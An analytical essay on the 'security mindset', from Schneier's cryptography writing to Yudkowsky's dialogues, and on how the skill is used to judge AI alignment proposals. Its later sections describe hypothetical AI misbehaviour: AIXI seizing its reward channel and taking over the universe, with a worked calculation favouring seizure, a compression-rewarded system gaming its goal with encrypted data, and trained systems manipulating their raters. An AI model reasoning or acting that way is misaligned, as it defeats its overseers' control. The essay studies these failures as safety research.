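# The security mindset as a skill for judging AI alignment proposals

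## What is the security mindset, and where did the idea come from?

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could fail, or how someone could make it fail. The term comes from computer security, whose practitioners have to assume that strangers will search their systems for a way in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, and others later applied it to making AI safe. There it supports the claim that a few people can reliably see flaws in a safety plan that others cannot.

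Cryptographer Bruce Schneier's March 2008 essay *The Security Mindset* gave the account that most later writers start from. His first example is a toy ant farm. Instead of ants, the box holds a card on which the buyer writes an address, and the company mails a tube of live ants there. A friend was amazed that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that anyone could use the card to have live ants sent to someone else. His second example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to one owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership later. Schneier thought of painting his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

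Both products work if people use them as intended, and Schneier immediately considers what happens if they don't. He wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how to make them fail. He thought this was unnatural for most people, including engineers, but almost involuntary for good security professionals, who can't enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. He also thought that a field such as cryptography or safecracking was far easier to teach than the mindset, though he called this speculation and cited no study.

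Schneier had held versions of the view for about a decade. In his newsletter, he told would-be cryptographers that their subject was a way of thinking, and that good security people tended to be tinkerers and Dungeons & Dragons players (Schneier, 1999). In his 2001 foreword to the textbook *Security Engineering*, he described security work as thinking like an alien.

### A course that tried to teach it

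Schneier's essay also drew attention to an undergraduate course at the University of Washington, where Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach the mindset directly. Kohno had explained this aim in a November 2007 post on the UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog, four months before Schneier's essay. He asked students to picture an advertisement for a new product, the "Miracle Foo". Most people's first reaction would be to want one, but someone who immediately wonders how a malicious person could subvert it has at least the makings of the security mindset.

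Students practised by writing weekly posts for the blog, some about the news and some "security reviews" of ordinary technology. The course staff's instructions, posted with *Example Security Review #4* on the same blog, required each review to name at least two assets worth protecting, two possible adversaries and two weaknesses, then to propose defences and weigh the risks. The students reviewed pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and dormitory rooms.

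Schneier singled out one student's *Security Review* (2008) of a Toyota service centre in Bellevue, Washington. When she went to collect her car, she found that she had left her purse at home. Her husband had bought the car and dropped it off, and only his name was in the dealer's database. She gave the attendant a last name and drove away. Most customers would have been pleased, but she worked out how a thief could do the same by overhearing a customer in the morning, guessing a common surname, or striking up a conversation in the dealer's shuttle van.

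She then concluded that the dealer didn't need to change anything. The owner would discover the theft when they came to collect the car, the police would look for the plates, the dealer might have the thief on video, and the penalties were heavy. Schneier thought her analysis was open to quibbles, but he treated those as a matter of domain expertise and cared more that she had noticed the question at all. His own example shows that noticing a system can fail differs from estimating how often it will fail and how much harm that will do. Her estimate required facts about car registration and police practice, which a habit of suspicion doesn't provide.

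### Harmless failures

An unexpected tube of ants does little harm, and Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thought this was the revealing part of the story. In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he argued that people with the mindset take an interest even in failures that do no damage. A clever adversary who can make a system do several odd but harmless things can sometimes combine them into a serious attack.

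His example was donotreply.com. Companies that send bulk email often do not want replies, so some gave a made-up sender's address at that domain. But Chet Faliszek had bought the domain in 2000 as a lark, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008), which summarises a *Washington Post* report by Brian Krebs. When customers replied, their mail went to him. He received financial correspondence meant for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, network diagrams and vulnerability data from a bank, and mail from the Department of Homeland Security.

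Felten reasoned that the senders must have known they did not control the domain, and so must have thought any stray replies would be harmless. They could have avoided the trouble by thinking hard about what mail might end up there, or by closing the gap on principle without working out what might go wrong. Felten wrote that the second approach always protects the sender, while the first works only if the sender is clever enough to foresee the danger. One of his readers thought it more likely that the senders assumed nobody would reply, and never thought of automatic systems that return undeliverable mail to the sender's address, sometimes with the original message attached.

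The rule was easy to follow in this case, since a company could have used an address at its own domain. The rule is less clearly right for a large system with thousands of oddities and a limited budget, and Felten acknowledged that many harmless failures never lead to serious problems.

### "Show me what you've broken"

If people differ this much in what they notice, a designer's own confidence is poor evidence that a design is safe. Cryptographers had made this idea a professional norm well before 2008. In a newsletter item for amateur designers of ciphers (methods of scrambling a message so that only the holder of a key can read it), Schneier (1998) reported that he saw about two new amateur designs a week, and that the odds of any being secure were slim. He wrote that anyone can create a cipher they cannot break themselves, but it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after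 years of trying. The only way to show that a cipher is this strong, he argued, is to let the best cryptographers try to break it.

Suppose a cipher's designer would miss a real flaw 95 times in 100. The designer would find nothing wrong with a sound cipher, and would usually find nothing wrong with a flawed one, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the cipher is sound. Now suppose ten analysts examine the cipher, each of whom would miss the flaw half the time. If their blind spots are unrelated, all ten would miss it only about once in a thousand times, so if none of them finds a flaw, that is strong evidence that the cipher is sound.

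Expert critics often share blind spots, so public scrutiny can take many years to find an error. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a mid-1990s paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, collects errors in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove their identities to one another. Needham had co-designed one of these protocols in 1978. It was only three messages long, but seventeen years passed before a researcher named Lowe pointed out that an impostor could sit in the middle of it. When Alice opened a conversation with the impostor, he could relay her messages to Bob, let her unwittingly answer Bob's challenge, and so convince Bob that he was Alice. Anderson and Needham compare the trick to playing two grandmasters by post and relaying each one's moves to the other. A flaw in another published protocol, by Denning and Sacco, took twelve years to find.

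Suspicion of designers' confidence in their own work predates computers. In *Schneier's Law*, a 2011 post, Schneier traced it to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone slightly acquainted with deciphering believes they can construct a cipher nobody else can decipher. Schneier emphasized that people then wrongly offer their failure to break their own system as proof of its strength. His reply to anyone who vouches for a system was "Show me what you've broken". He had given amateurs the same advice in 1998, telling them to break ciphers that others had already broken, without looking at the answers, then break new ones and publish the results, and only then design their own. He said that anyone could have produced something like Twofish, a cipher he helped design, and that its strength came from more than 1,000 hours of analysis by people experienced in breaking other designs.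 Financial Cryptography (2006), a blog on the subject, put the proper apprenticeship at about a decade of attacking other people's work.

Under this norm, people come to trust designs that have survived attack and critics whose past attacks have worked. By 2011 Schneier was calling the designer's credentials an essential part of evaluating a system. In cryptography, this differs from ordinary deference to authority because other people can check a published break for themselves, whatever they think of its author. The norm still puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Schneier acknowledged that experts would not give a second glance to a cipher that an unknown person posted to an internet newsgroup, so a sound design could go unread.

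### The engineers' objection

Within hours, engineers disputed Schneier's contrast in the comments under his essay. Several wrote that good engineering already consists largely of studying failure. One pointed to Henry Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, which another had read as a first-year student. A third described an engineer who joins two expensive castings with a cheap bolt instead of the strongest one, so that the bolt breaks under stress and the castings survive. The harshest critic thought that police officers and accountants think about failure too, and that security people liked to believe they were special.

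Other readers answered that engineers and security professionals study different failures. An engineer asks what happens if a flood softens the soil under a building, while a security professional asks what happens if someone who understands the building wants it to fall. A test engineer with 17 years in an electronics plant agreed, saying he was professionally paranoid about how equipment breaks down by itself but gave little thought to sabotage.

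Schneier (1999) had drawn this distinction more than eight years earlier in *Why Computers Are Insecure*, using a phrase from Anderson and Needham. Safety engineers program "Murphy's computer", where faults occur at random, while security engineers program "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent forces the worst fault at the worst moment. Ordinary testing helps with random faults but does little against an opponent, because the inputs that matter are ones no normal user would produce.

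A commenter on Felten's post showed how much a program's odds of failing can depend on who chooses its input. Suppose a program marks the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. The chance that the same string turns up inside the attachment is so small (he put it at one in $2^{192}$) that a programmer can ignore it. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identifier, the time and a counter, someone who knows those can predict the string and plant it in the attachment, and the odds may rise to one in a hundred.

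One engineer on the same page still disagreed. He argued that over billions of events, chance is more devious than any human adversary, so he modelled random failures as deliberate attacks even when nobody was attacking. His argument seems right, and it shows that security people aren't the only ones with the habit, but there is still a difference between failures that happen by chance and failures that someone seeks out.

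Colin Percival, a programmer trained in mathematics, objected on different grounds in *Security is Mathematics* (2008), arguing that university mathematics departments had taught this mindset for centuries. The average mark on the first examination in his second-year analysis course was 29 per cent, because a proof with a single unwarranted assumption was wrong. He added that most security holes come from the kind of rare cases that a proof has to cover. A reader of Schneier's essay replied that mathematical systems are usually closed and real ones are not, so an attacker may win by a route outside the axioms. Schneier's view was closer to Percival's than this exchange suggests, since in 1999 he had told aspiring cryptographers to study mathematics where the teaching emphasised proofs. The low marks show that Percival's course was hard, but neither he nor Schneier offered experimental evidence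 on whether students carry the habit into other fields.

### From security to AI alignment

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. This is difficult partly because training rewards behaviour that looks right to the grader, so a system can learn to satisfy the grader without acquiring the intended goal.

An alignment proposal is a plan for aligning AI systems. For example, a proposal might be to train a system on human ratings of its answers, or to have one AI system check another's work. The plan relies on reasons to expect that it will work, often on systems more capable than any available for testing.

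A tacit skill is one that a person can use without being able to explain fully how it works. The usual example is riding a bicycle. A closer example for the security mindset is a chess master who sees at a glance that a position is lost and has to search for the reasons afterwards.

Yudkowsky applied the security mindset to AI alignment in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The dialogue also splits the mindset into an easier and a harder half. Coral, one of its speakers, plays down the human adversary. She argues that security is hard because some force selects strongly for particular outcomes, and so drives a system into states that its designer never imagined. A powerful AI system could be such a force without any malice. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety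 researchers, opens with Schneier's contrast and likewise argues that a system smarter than its designers may find unforeseen ways to get whatever it is optimising for, much as an attacker finds an unforeseen way in. Yudkowsky and others build on this with a claim about people. They hold that a few individuals have the skill to a high degree, reliably see why an alignment proposal would fail when other capable researchers see nothing wrong, and cannot fully explain how they do it. If so, such a person's judgment that a proposal would fail is evidence against it, beyond any argument they can write down.

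## What did Yudkowsky add, and why does he say it cannot be fully explained?

Yudkowsky set out his version of the security mindset in two fictional dialogues from November 2017, in which Amber, a philanthropist, questions Coral, a computer security professional. MIRI published the first, and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017) continues the conversation. Coral largely speaks for Yudkowsky, who at one point interrupts the story to describe his own reasoning about AI.

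Yudkowsky applied Schneier's habit to cases where nobody is hostile. He also made several claims about how rare the harder half of the skill is.

### How a search finds rare failures

Amber asks why keeping intruders out should be harder than preventing ordinary crashes. Coral answers with arithmetic. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, has $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, which is roughly $10^{2400}$. If $10^{100}$ of these make it do something harmful that its designer never intended, only one input in $10^{2300}$ is harmful. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would typically run for about $10^{2291}$ seconds before receiving one, while the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

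Someone who understands the program doesn't have to pick inputs at random, though Coral says only that they may be able to find a bad input. How hard this is depends on what they can learn as they search. In the easiest case, they are looking for one particular kilobyte and find out after each try whether the next byte is right. A byte has 256 possible values, so they need at most 256 × 1,000 = 256,000 tries, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond at a billion tries a second. If failed tries reveal nothing and they can't read the code, they have to guess.

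Amber concludes that programmers face adversaries who may be cleverer than they are. Coral calls this almost right but says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Optimization pressure is a search or selection process that favours certain outcomes, so it can reach rare states that chance would not. The byte-by-byte search would work just as well if a mindless program ran it, which is why Yudkowsky extends the argument from hackers to AI. Coral adds that if a system has no bad states, the searcher's cleverness doesn't matter.

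### The password file

Coral says many programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which she calls ordinary paranoia. The harder half of the security mindset is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Amber suggests calling this "deep security", and Coral accepts the name without much enthusiasm.

Coral's main example is a computer that checks passwords against a list on its disk. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that an attacker will read the list, and so hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. The passwords are safe if nobody can read that part, but Coral is uncomfortable relying on that assumption. The protective code runs less often than other code, so it may be more likely to contain bugs, and there may be some way to get data off the disk without going through it.

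Amber proposes encrypting the list. But the computer has to decrypt the list to check a password, so it must store the key somewhere, and an attacker who can steal the list may be able to steal the key too. Amber points out that the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't also encrypt the key, hide the second key somewhere else, and continue until there are seven keys. Amber feels that this is silly but can't say why.

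The thefts aren't independent, because an attacker who has stolen the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can use it to get the other five. If the chance of stealing each key is one in ten, the chance of stealing all seven therefore stays close to one in ten, whereas it would be one in ten million if the thefts were independent. Adding hiding places could even raise the chance, because each one needs more code, and any of that code might contain a bug that exposes the disk.

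Coral would rather store only a one-way hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When someone types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing in a hash doesn't log anyone in.

If the passwords are hidden, encrypted or protected by seven keys, the system can still produce every one of them, so its safety depends on nobody tricking it into doing so. Once they are hashed, the system can't recover them from the stored data, so the safety story (the chain of reasons and assumptions that supports the belief that a system is safe) no longer has to assume that nobody will trick it. Coral would still protect the file in case someone secretly breaks the hash function, but only as a second line of defence.

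Yudkowsky's AI example works the same way. He was discussing how to stop an AI system from improving itself too much overnight with nobody watching, and the other person doubted that it could improve so fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. If the system measures its own improvement and suspends itself at a set limit until a programmer approves, the design no longer depends on how fast the system improves, though he acknowledged that the measurement and suspension still have to work.

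MIRI's dialogue also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where daozaich, a former security consultant, listed weaknesses that remain when passwords are hashed. A thief who steals the hashes can test guesses on their own computer, with no login page to slow them down. The user also still sends the real password to the server at every login, where a memory leak or malicious script could reveal it. daozaich sketched a protocol in which the user's computer proves that it knows the password without sending it, so the protocol doesn't rely, as Coral's design does, on the server keeping the received password safe.

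Another reader, niconiconi, defended redundancy. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, splits a key into shares that different people can hold, so that a thief has to rob several of them. Amber's seven keys were a similar idea, but her scheme failed because they were all on one disk, where a single break-in could expose them all. Coral partly agrees with niconiconi. She accepts extra defences if they don't make the system harder to understand, but she wants one main defence that should hold without them.

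### Two skills or one?

Amber isn't convinced that deep security is a separate way of thinking, because hashing looks to her like a cleverer idea of the same kind as her own. On LessWrong, John_Maxwell made the same objection after taking a computer security class, arguing that the two levels probably lie on a continuum. The class's exam marks had a single peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack might have produced two. This is weak evidence, because exam marks can depend more on knowledge of the course than on talent.

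Coral replies that "real-world categories are often fuzzy". She still guesses that whoever popularised passwords with mixed letters, cases and numbers was thinking differently from whoever first thought of measuring how unpredictable a password is. She says the difference exists whether it is called qualitative or quantitative, because deep ideas are rarer, as are the people who have them.

I think that reply gives up most of what was in dispute.

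If the skill varies along a continuum, we would expect the best ideas to be rare, just as very tall people are rare. A continuum gives less support to the idea that many people cannot cross a threshold however much they practise.

The line between ordinary paranoia and deep security is also hard to draw. Coral treats the donotreply.com case, in which companies let customers' replies go to a domain the companies didn't own, as a failure of deep security. AlexMennen thought ordinary paranoia should have caught it, and Stuart_Armstrong answered that most things are obvious in retrospect. If hashing is deep because it removes an assumption, daozaich's protocol is deeper still, which suggests that depth is a matter of degree.

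The forum wiki page *Security Mindset* gives a better reason to separate the two. A person could find and patch flaws in a design forever without making it secure. To build a secure system, they need a positive argument for its safety that rests on few assumptions, each very certain. Someone could be good at finding holes and bad at building such arguments. But Coral also credits deep security with noticing shaky assumptions early, and a judge of other people's proposals needs that ability more than the ability to build.

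### Four claims about the skill

Coral makes four claims about the skill, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

She calls it a quality of thinking that is "not entirely effable", meaning nobody can put all of it into words. She compares herself to a mathematician explaining why one route to a proof looks more promising than another, because a listener can follow the whole explanation without becoming a mathematician.

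Coral still explains quite a lot. When Amber asks how to train deep security, Coral suggests writing down the safety story as neutral facts, then asking whether you really believe each one. She wants facts like "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy", which makes each password at least as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses, and "no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses". There are about 1.1 quadrillion sequences of 50 coin tosses, so a trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given 50-bit password. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't count as a neutral fact, because it only restates the hope that the attacker fails.

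The limit of a trillion guesses depends on further assumptions: one guess per second on each connection, for less than a month, over fewer than 300,000 connections. Together, these allow about 780 billion guesses. Writing the assumptions down makes a weak one easier to see. The limit of one guess per second applies only to attackers who use the login page. Someone who steals the password hashes can guess on their own machines, and at a billion guesses a second could try all the possibilities in 13 days.

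Coral admits she is "wildly guessing" that the exercise helps. She has little trouble explaining deep ideas people have already had, but she can't teach a method for having the next one. So a critic with this skill should often be able to say which assumption in a plan looks doubtful, even if they can't say how they noticed it.

Coral also calls the security mindset "a distinct cognitive talent from g factor or even programming ability". The g factor is the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. She thinks no level of genius guarantees even ordinary paranoia. Her example of someone who lacks it is the amateur who invents Fast XOR, a hopeless cipher that combines a message with a repeated password. If asked what could go wrong, the inventor may answer that losing the password would destroy the data forever, because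 the encryption is too strong. This example illustrates the lack of the ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is independent of intelligence.

Her third claim is that "many people, possibly including you, will prove unable to think in this way". She hedges this elsewhere, saying that talent benefits greatly from practice and that some people may have the ability but be afraid to use it. A reader of the second dialogue who had discussed it with Yudkowsky beforehand agreed that he hadn't given much evidence that the skill is often untrainable, but thought his goal was to bring the hypothesis to people's attention rather than to defend it in detail.

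Finally, Coral worries that "an ordinary paranoid would have a hard time telling the difference" between a real expert and an impostor. She borrows this argument from the programmer and investor Paul Graham. In *Great Hackers*, Graham (2004) asked why American cars were so ugly when car companies could hire great designers. He answered that managers without taste can't recognise a great designer, even with the help of portfolios and prizes, and called this the design paradox. Coral similarly argues that Samsung couldn't hire another Steve Jobs, because it would end up with someone good at pretending to be him.

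Graham's essay supports Coral less than this suggests. He wrote that even great programmers can't recognise one another until they have worked together, and don't know how good they are themselves. He thought Trevor Blackwell, whom he later considered a great programmer, was a complete idiot when they first met. But Coral says that people with the security mindset can notice when others lack it, and she is willing to judge a man she has never met. In another essay, Graham wrote that people's confidence in their ability to recognise good design has no correlation with the ability, "except possibly a negative one".

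In computer security, outsiders also have ways around the paradox. lc (2022), in *"Just hiring people" is sometimes still actually possible*, pointed out that a company can pay outside hackers to attack it and see whether they get in. A five-day test costs about $20,000 per hacker, and almost every Fortune 500 company buys such tests regularly. lc attributed much of the bad hiring that still happens to other causes, such as letting heads of security choose who tests their own work. lc granted that the paradox may be a pressing problem where failure is irrecoverable, such as in evaluating alignment solutions.

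### Does an insecure Internet show that the skill is rare?

Coral argues repeatedly in both dialogues that the Internet would be far more secure if a few platitudes could teach the skill, if intelligent people automatically had it, or if investors could reliably hire for it. Her argument assumes that the people who build the Internet would make it secure if they knew how.

Security economists have given good reasons to doubt that. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson compared cash machine fraud across countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security than the European ones but suffered much less fraud. Anderson also argued that shipping a product quickly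 and getting it right by version 3 is rational in markets where the first company to attract users tends to win.

Anderson and Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* that vendors could make more secure software but have little incentive to, partly because buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software. They compare this to a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, which buyers can't tell apart. At an average price of $1,500, nobody will sell a good car, so the price falls towards $1,000 and only bad cars are for sale. This gives Coral some support, because here too people can't recognise quality. But software buyers fail to recognise a secure product, and the vendors may have plenty of skill that nobody will pay them to use.

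Schneier himself has offered the economic explanation. In *Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Schneier (2005) wrote that many security systems fail less for technical reasons than because of misplaced incentives, since the people who could protect a system often aren't the ones harmed when it fails. Coral also accepts part of this explanation, saying that leaving holes to fix later isn't the wrong decision for software that holds nothing valuable and can't hurt anyone.

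The Internet's insecurity is poor evidence that the skill is rare, because weak incentives would leave the Internet insecure even if the skill were common. Attackers also have an advantage, so even very capable defenders would often lose. In a calculation by Anderson, a defender who has found 100,000 of a program's million bugs has only a one-in-ten chance of having found the particular bug an attacker is using.

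Coral's more specific evidence is that some websites require passwords to mix capitals, lower-case letters and numbers. This rule accepts "Password1!" but rejects a long, unpredictable phrase in lower case. Coral takes this to show that the company had nobody with both the skill and the authority to object. John_Maxwell suggested a more ordinary explanation: checking for required characters is much easier than measuring unpredictability, and programmers mostly want to finish the feature.

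Coral was right about the rule. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US government standard, forbids such requirements and sets a minimum length instead, which is 15 characters when a password is the only safeguard. A company can now follow the better rule without employing anyone who could have thought of it. Coral would say this helps only with familiar problems, because a project doing something new has no standard to follow.

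### The logistic success curve

The second dialogue is about such a project. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. She worries that someone will trick the drones into handing over money. Mr. Topaz, who runs the company, replies that of course they won't program the drones to give money to just anyone. Coral concludes that he can only picture his system working as intended, and that he lacks even ordinary paranoia.

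Amber hopes that some advice might at least raise the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10%. Coral answers that success often follows a logistic curve, on which effort multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If $o$ is the odds in favour of success, the probability is

$$p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but that would only raise his chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement would help a project with a 15% chance much more. Its odds of success would go from 15:85 to 75:85, which raises its chance by 32 percentage points, to about 47%.

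The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the starting odds, which Coral gets from Amber's secondhand description of one man. One reader asked whether Coral could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once. The same reader mentioned PayPal, which succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, even though its founders hadn't known at the start that fraud would be a problem.

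Even a little doubt about Coral's judgment changes the result a great deal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged Topaz and that his project has a 15% chance of success. Multiplying his odds by five would then add about 0.32 percentage points to his overall chance, roughly 800 times the gain on her own figures, so nearly all the value of advising him would come from the possibility that she is wrong.

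### How does Coral know that she has it?

Near the end of the first dialogue, Amber asks Coral how she knows she is one of the rare people with a deep security mindset. Amber suggests that Coral's high opinion of herself might be due to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate their ability.

Coral responds by warning that some readers who could develop the skill won't try, because they fear being among those who only imagine they have it. Coral says anyone who can feel the difference between deep and shallow ideas should at least try to produce some deep ones. Amber objects that this advice will encourage overconfident people. Coral replies that they will be overconfident anyway, and that other people's modesty won't stop them.

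This is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to practise, but it doesn't answer Amber's question. A person who is wrong about having the skill might also feel that they can tell deep ideas from shallow ones. Coral's fourth claim makes this worse, because people who can't recognise the skill in others have no obvious way to check for it in themselves. Schneier's test for anyone who vouches for a system was to ask what they had broken, and Coral never mentions having broken anything.

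## How is the skill used to judge alignment proposals?

Coral never says what she has broken, but Yudkowsky and his colleagues have described alignment proposals that they think someone found to be fatally flawed. *AI safety mindset*, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in August 2017, gives two detailed examples. In both, a researcher proposed a goal for an AI system and imagined the system pursuing it in a way they liked. A critic then asked what would best satisfy the goal.

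### An agent that seizes its own reward

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, which is a number it receives through an input channel. AIXI is uncomputable, so no real machine could run it, but its definition is exact enough for people to work out what such an agent would do.

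According to *AI safety mindset*, Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control its reward channel and train it to please them by sending a high number when they liked what it did. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's who had spent a summer working with Yudkowsky, looked for a way for AIXI to get more reward and pointed out that it could take control of the channel from the programmers. In an extreme version, it would build nanotechnology and take over the universe so that nobody could interrupt the reward.

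An example with invented numbers shows why AIXI might prefer to seize its reward channel. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and AIXI expects to run for a million steps. Obedience would earn it 0.6 per step, or 600,000 in total. Seizing the channel would take 10,000 steps without any reward and has a 70% chance of working. If it works, AIXI gets 1 on each of the remaining 990,000 steps, and if it fails, AIXI gets nothing. The expected reward from the attempt is 0.7 × 990,000 = 693,000, which is more than obedience would earn, so AIXI makes the attempt.

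AIXI's definition contains nothing about what its makers meant, so nobody can reply that the agent would surely know. *AI safety mindset* calls this the first case in which someone could point out that a design for general intelligence would kill everyone, and others could agree that the specification implied it. That claim is slightly stronger than the mathematics supports, because the definition implies only that AIXI will seize the channel if it expects to gain by doing so, which depends on the world. If the chance of success were 60%, the attempt would be worth only 594,000 and AIXI would obey.

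AIXI is also defined to seek reward, whereas a system trained with rewards might end up seeking something else. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, explains in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) that the argument isn't a prediction that trained systems will seize their rewards. A system that seeks what its trainers want and one that seeks only the reward could behave identically during training, so the rewards alone can't rule out the dangerous one.

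Demski mentions a partial remedy from Everitt and colleagues, in which people also rate situations that the system isn't in. They could give a low score to a situation where it has tampered with its reward. But the system might then try to manipulate whoever gives those ratings, so Demski doesn't think this solves the problem.

### Rewarding compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, suggested a goal that needs no reward button. He argued at the Singularity Summit that a system with the goal of improving its compression of sensory data would do science and create art. Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits. A law of motion can replace a long table of planetary positions with a short formula, so a system with this goal has some reason to look for laws.

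*AI safety mindset* accepts that science might improve compression more than doing nothing would. But the system could do far better by surrounding itself with devices that produce long strings of zeros, encrypt them, and later reveal the key. An encrypted gigabyte looks like eight billion random bits, which the system can't compress until it has the key. Then it can describe the whole gigabyte in perhaps a few thousand bits. The system needs the encryption because its goal is to improve compression, and plain zeros are easy to compress from the start, leaving little to improve.

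The article makes this argument in words, but we can give a rough proof if we define the reward as the number of bits by which new knowledge shortens the system's description of what it has observed. If the system starts by storing $n$ bits as they are, no knowledge can save it more than $n$ bits. The encrypted zeros come within a few thousand bits of that limit, so a discovery about nature can't do noticeably better on the same amount of data.

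Schmidhuber could still change the definition, perhaps by counting only data that the system didn't arrange for itself. A critic would then have to start again by asking what counts as arranging data. The criticism is convincing, but it applies to one reading of an informal proposal, whereas Hay was criticising a finished definition.

*AI safety mindset* suggests that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to look for anything better than art and science, which he already valued. The criticism doesn't depend on this guess about his thinking. Anyone who claims that maximising a goal will lead to science is also claiming that nothing else would satisfy the goal better, which is much harder to defend.

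### What mathematics can settle

When a proposal is stated only in words, its author can answer every criticism with "Oh, of course I didn't mean that". This is one reason *AI safety mindset* recommends stating proposals mathematically where possible. It also recommends keeping proposals simple, because people can analyse a simple scheme and because extra parts often create weaknesses.

The German Enigma machine, which scrambled letters with rotating wheels, shows how added complexity can weaken a system. In 1926 its makers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the scrambling more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself. Codebreakers who guessed that a message contained a certain 20-letter phrase could slide the phrase along the encrypted message and discard every position where a letter lined up with itself. On average,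 that would eliminate just over half of the wrong positions before they did any harder work.

A system can be insecure even when a proof about it is correct. *AI safety mindset* describes a builder who puts a password-protected machine inside a fortress and proves that it can only ever answer "Yep" or "Nope". The machine checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker who times enough guesses can find the password character by character. The proof didn't cover how long the machine took to answer. People have used timing to discover valid login names on old Unix machines, and researchers demonstrated a more complicated version of the attack against secure web servers in 2003.

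A proof about an AI system could leave something out in the same way.

### Presuming that a scheme is flawed

*AI safety mindset* acknowledges that bridge engineers also ask how a bridge might fall down. But they have less reason than cryptographers to expect a failure, because a competent engineer's design will probably produce a good bridge, whereas most new ciphers are insecure.

The article borrows notation from mathematical logic to explain why. An engineer needs to find one design $d$ that stands up. A security designer needs one design that survives every attack $a$ an opponent could think of:

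$$\text{bridge: } \exists d\ \mathrm{Stands}(d) \qquad\qquad \text{security: } \exists d\ \forall a\ \mathrm{Survives}(d,a)$$

An engineer has succeeded if the bridge stands, but a cipher that has survived a thousand attacks may still be broken by the next one. The article offers this comparison only as a metaphor, and it exaggerates the contrast. A bridge also has to survive every load and storm it meets, although engineers know roughly how bad those will be.

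Readers of *My research methodology* (2021), an essay by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argued over the same comparison. One wrote that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but you could still reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Another replied that this bet depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the same for AI.

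*AI safety mindset* gives three reasons to presume that an alignment proposal is flawed. First, a powerful system will search hard for whatever best satisfies its goal, though alignment researcher Quintin Pope disputes that this describes training. Second, earlier proposals have failed to solve the whole problem, so the next one probably will too. Third, nobody has built a smarter-than-human system before, so there is no past experience to draw on as there is with bridges.

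Researchers are supposed to apply the presumption to their own ideas too. In college in the early 1970s, Philip Zimmermann, who later created the encryption program PGP, invented a cipher he thought no intelligence agency could crack. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

The article adds that people tend to find arguments for whatever they set out to show, so they should set out to show what is probably true. If most schemes fail, they should look for the flaw. This is good advice for someone improving their own scheme, but it makes a judge more likely to reject a sound one. Being right about most schemes doesn't show much skill either, because if 95 in 100 are flawed, someone who rejects them all without reading them will be right 95 times.

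*AI safety mindset* also proposes an "Omni Test", which asks whether an AI system would hurt people if it were all-knowing and all-powerful. The reasoning comes from careful software engineering. If NASA learned that a space probe's software would crash whenever seven planets lined up, it would fix the software without first calculating how often that happens. AIXI fails the test, and so would almost any system whose goal is slightly wrong, including many too weak to do harm. The test helps spot designs that are safe only because the system is weak, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a particular system is.

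MIRI used an exercise to train recruits in this way of thinking. A new researcher had to write a simple program that would do something useful and non-trivial on a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine with far more computing power than any real one. Anyone who didn't think they could do that had to write a simple program that would destroy the world. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do.

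Unlimited computing power makes the exercise harder to evade. The program can try every possible plan, so its author has to say exactly what it should look for, and a small mistake in that description can have enormous consequences. But the exercise has no answer key, so a recruit would probably have learned any blind spot the senior researchers shared.

### The claim in *AGI Ruin*

Each of these examples ends in an argument that other people can examine. *AI safety mindset* likewise says that experts should have a record of finding flaws and be able to explain those flaws to other researchers. Yudkowsky later made a much stronger claim about the ability to make such arguments.

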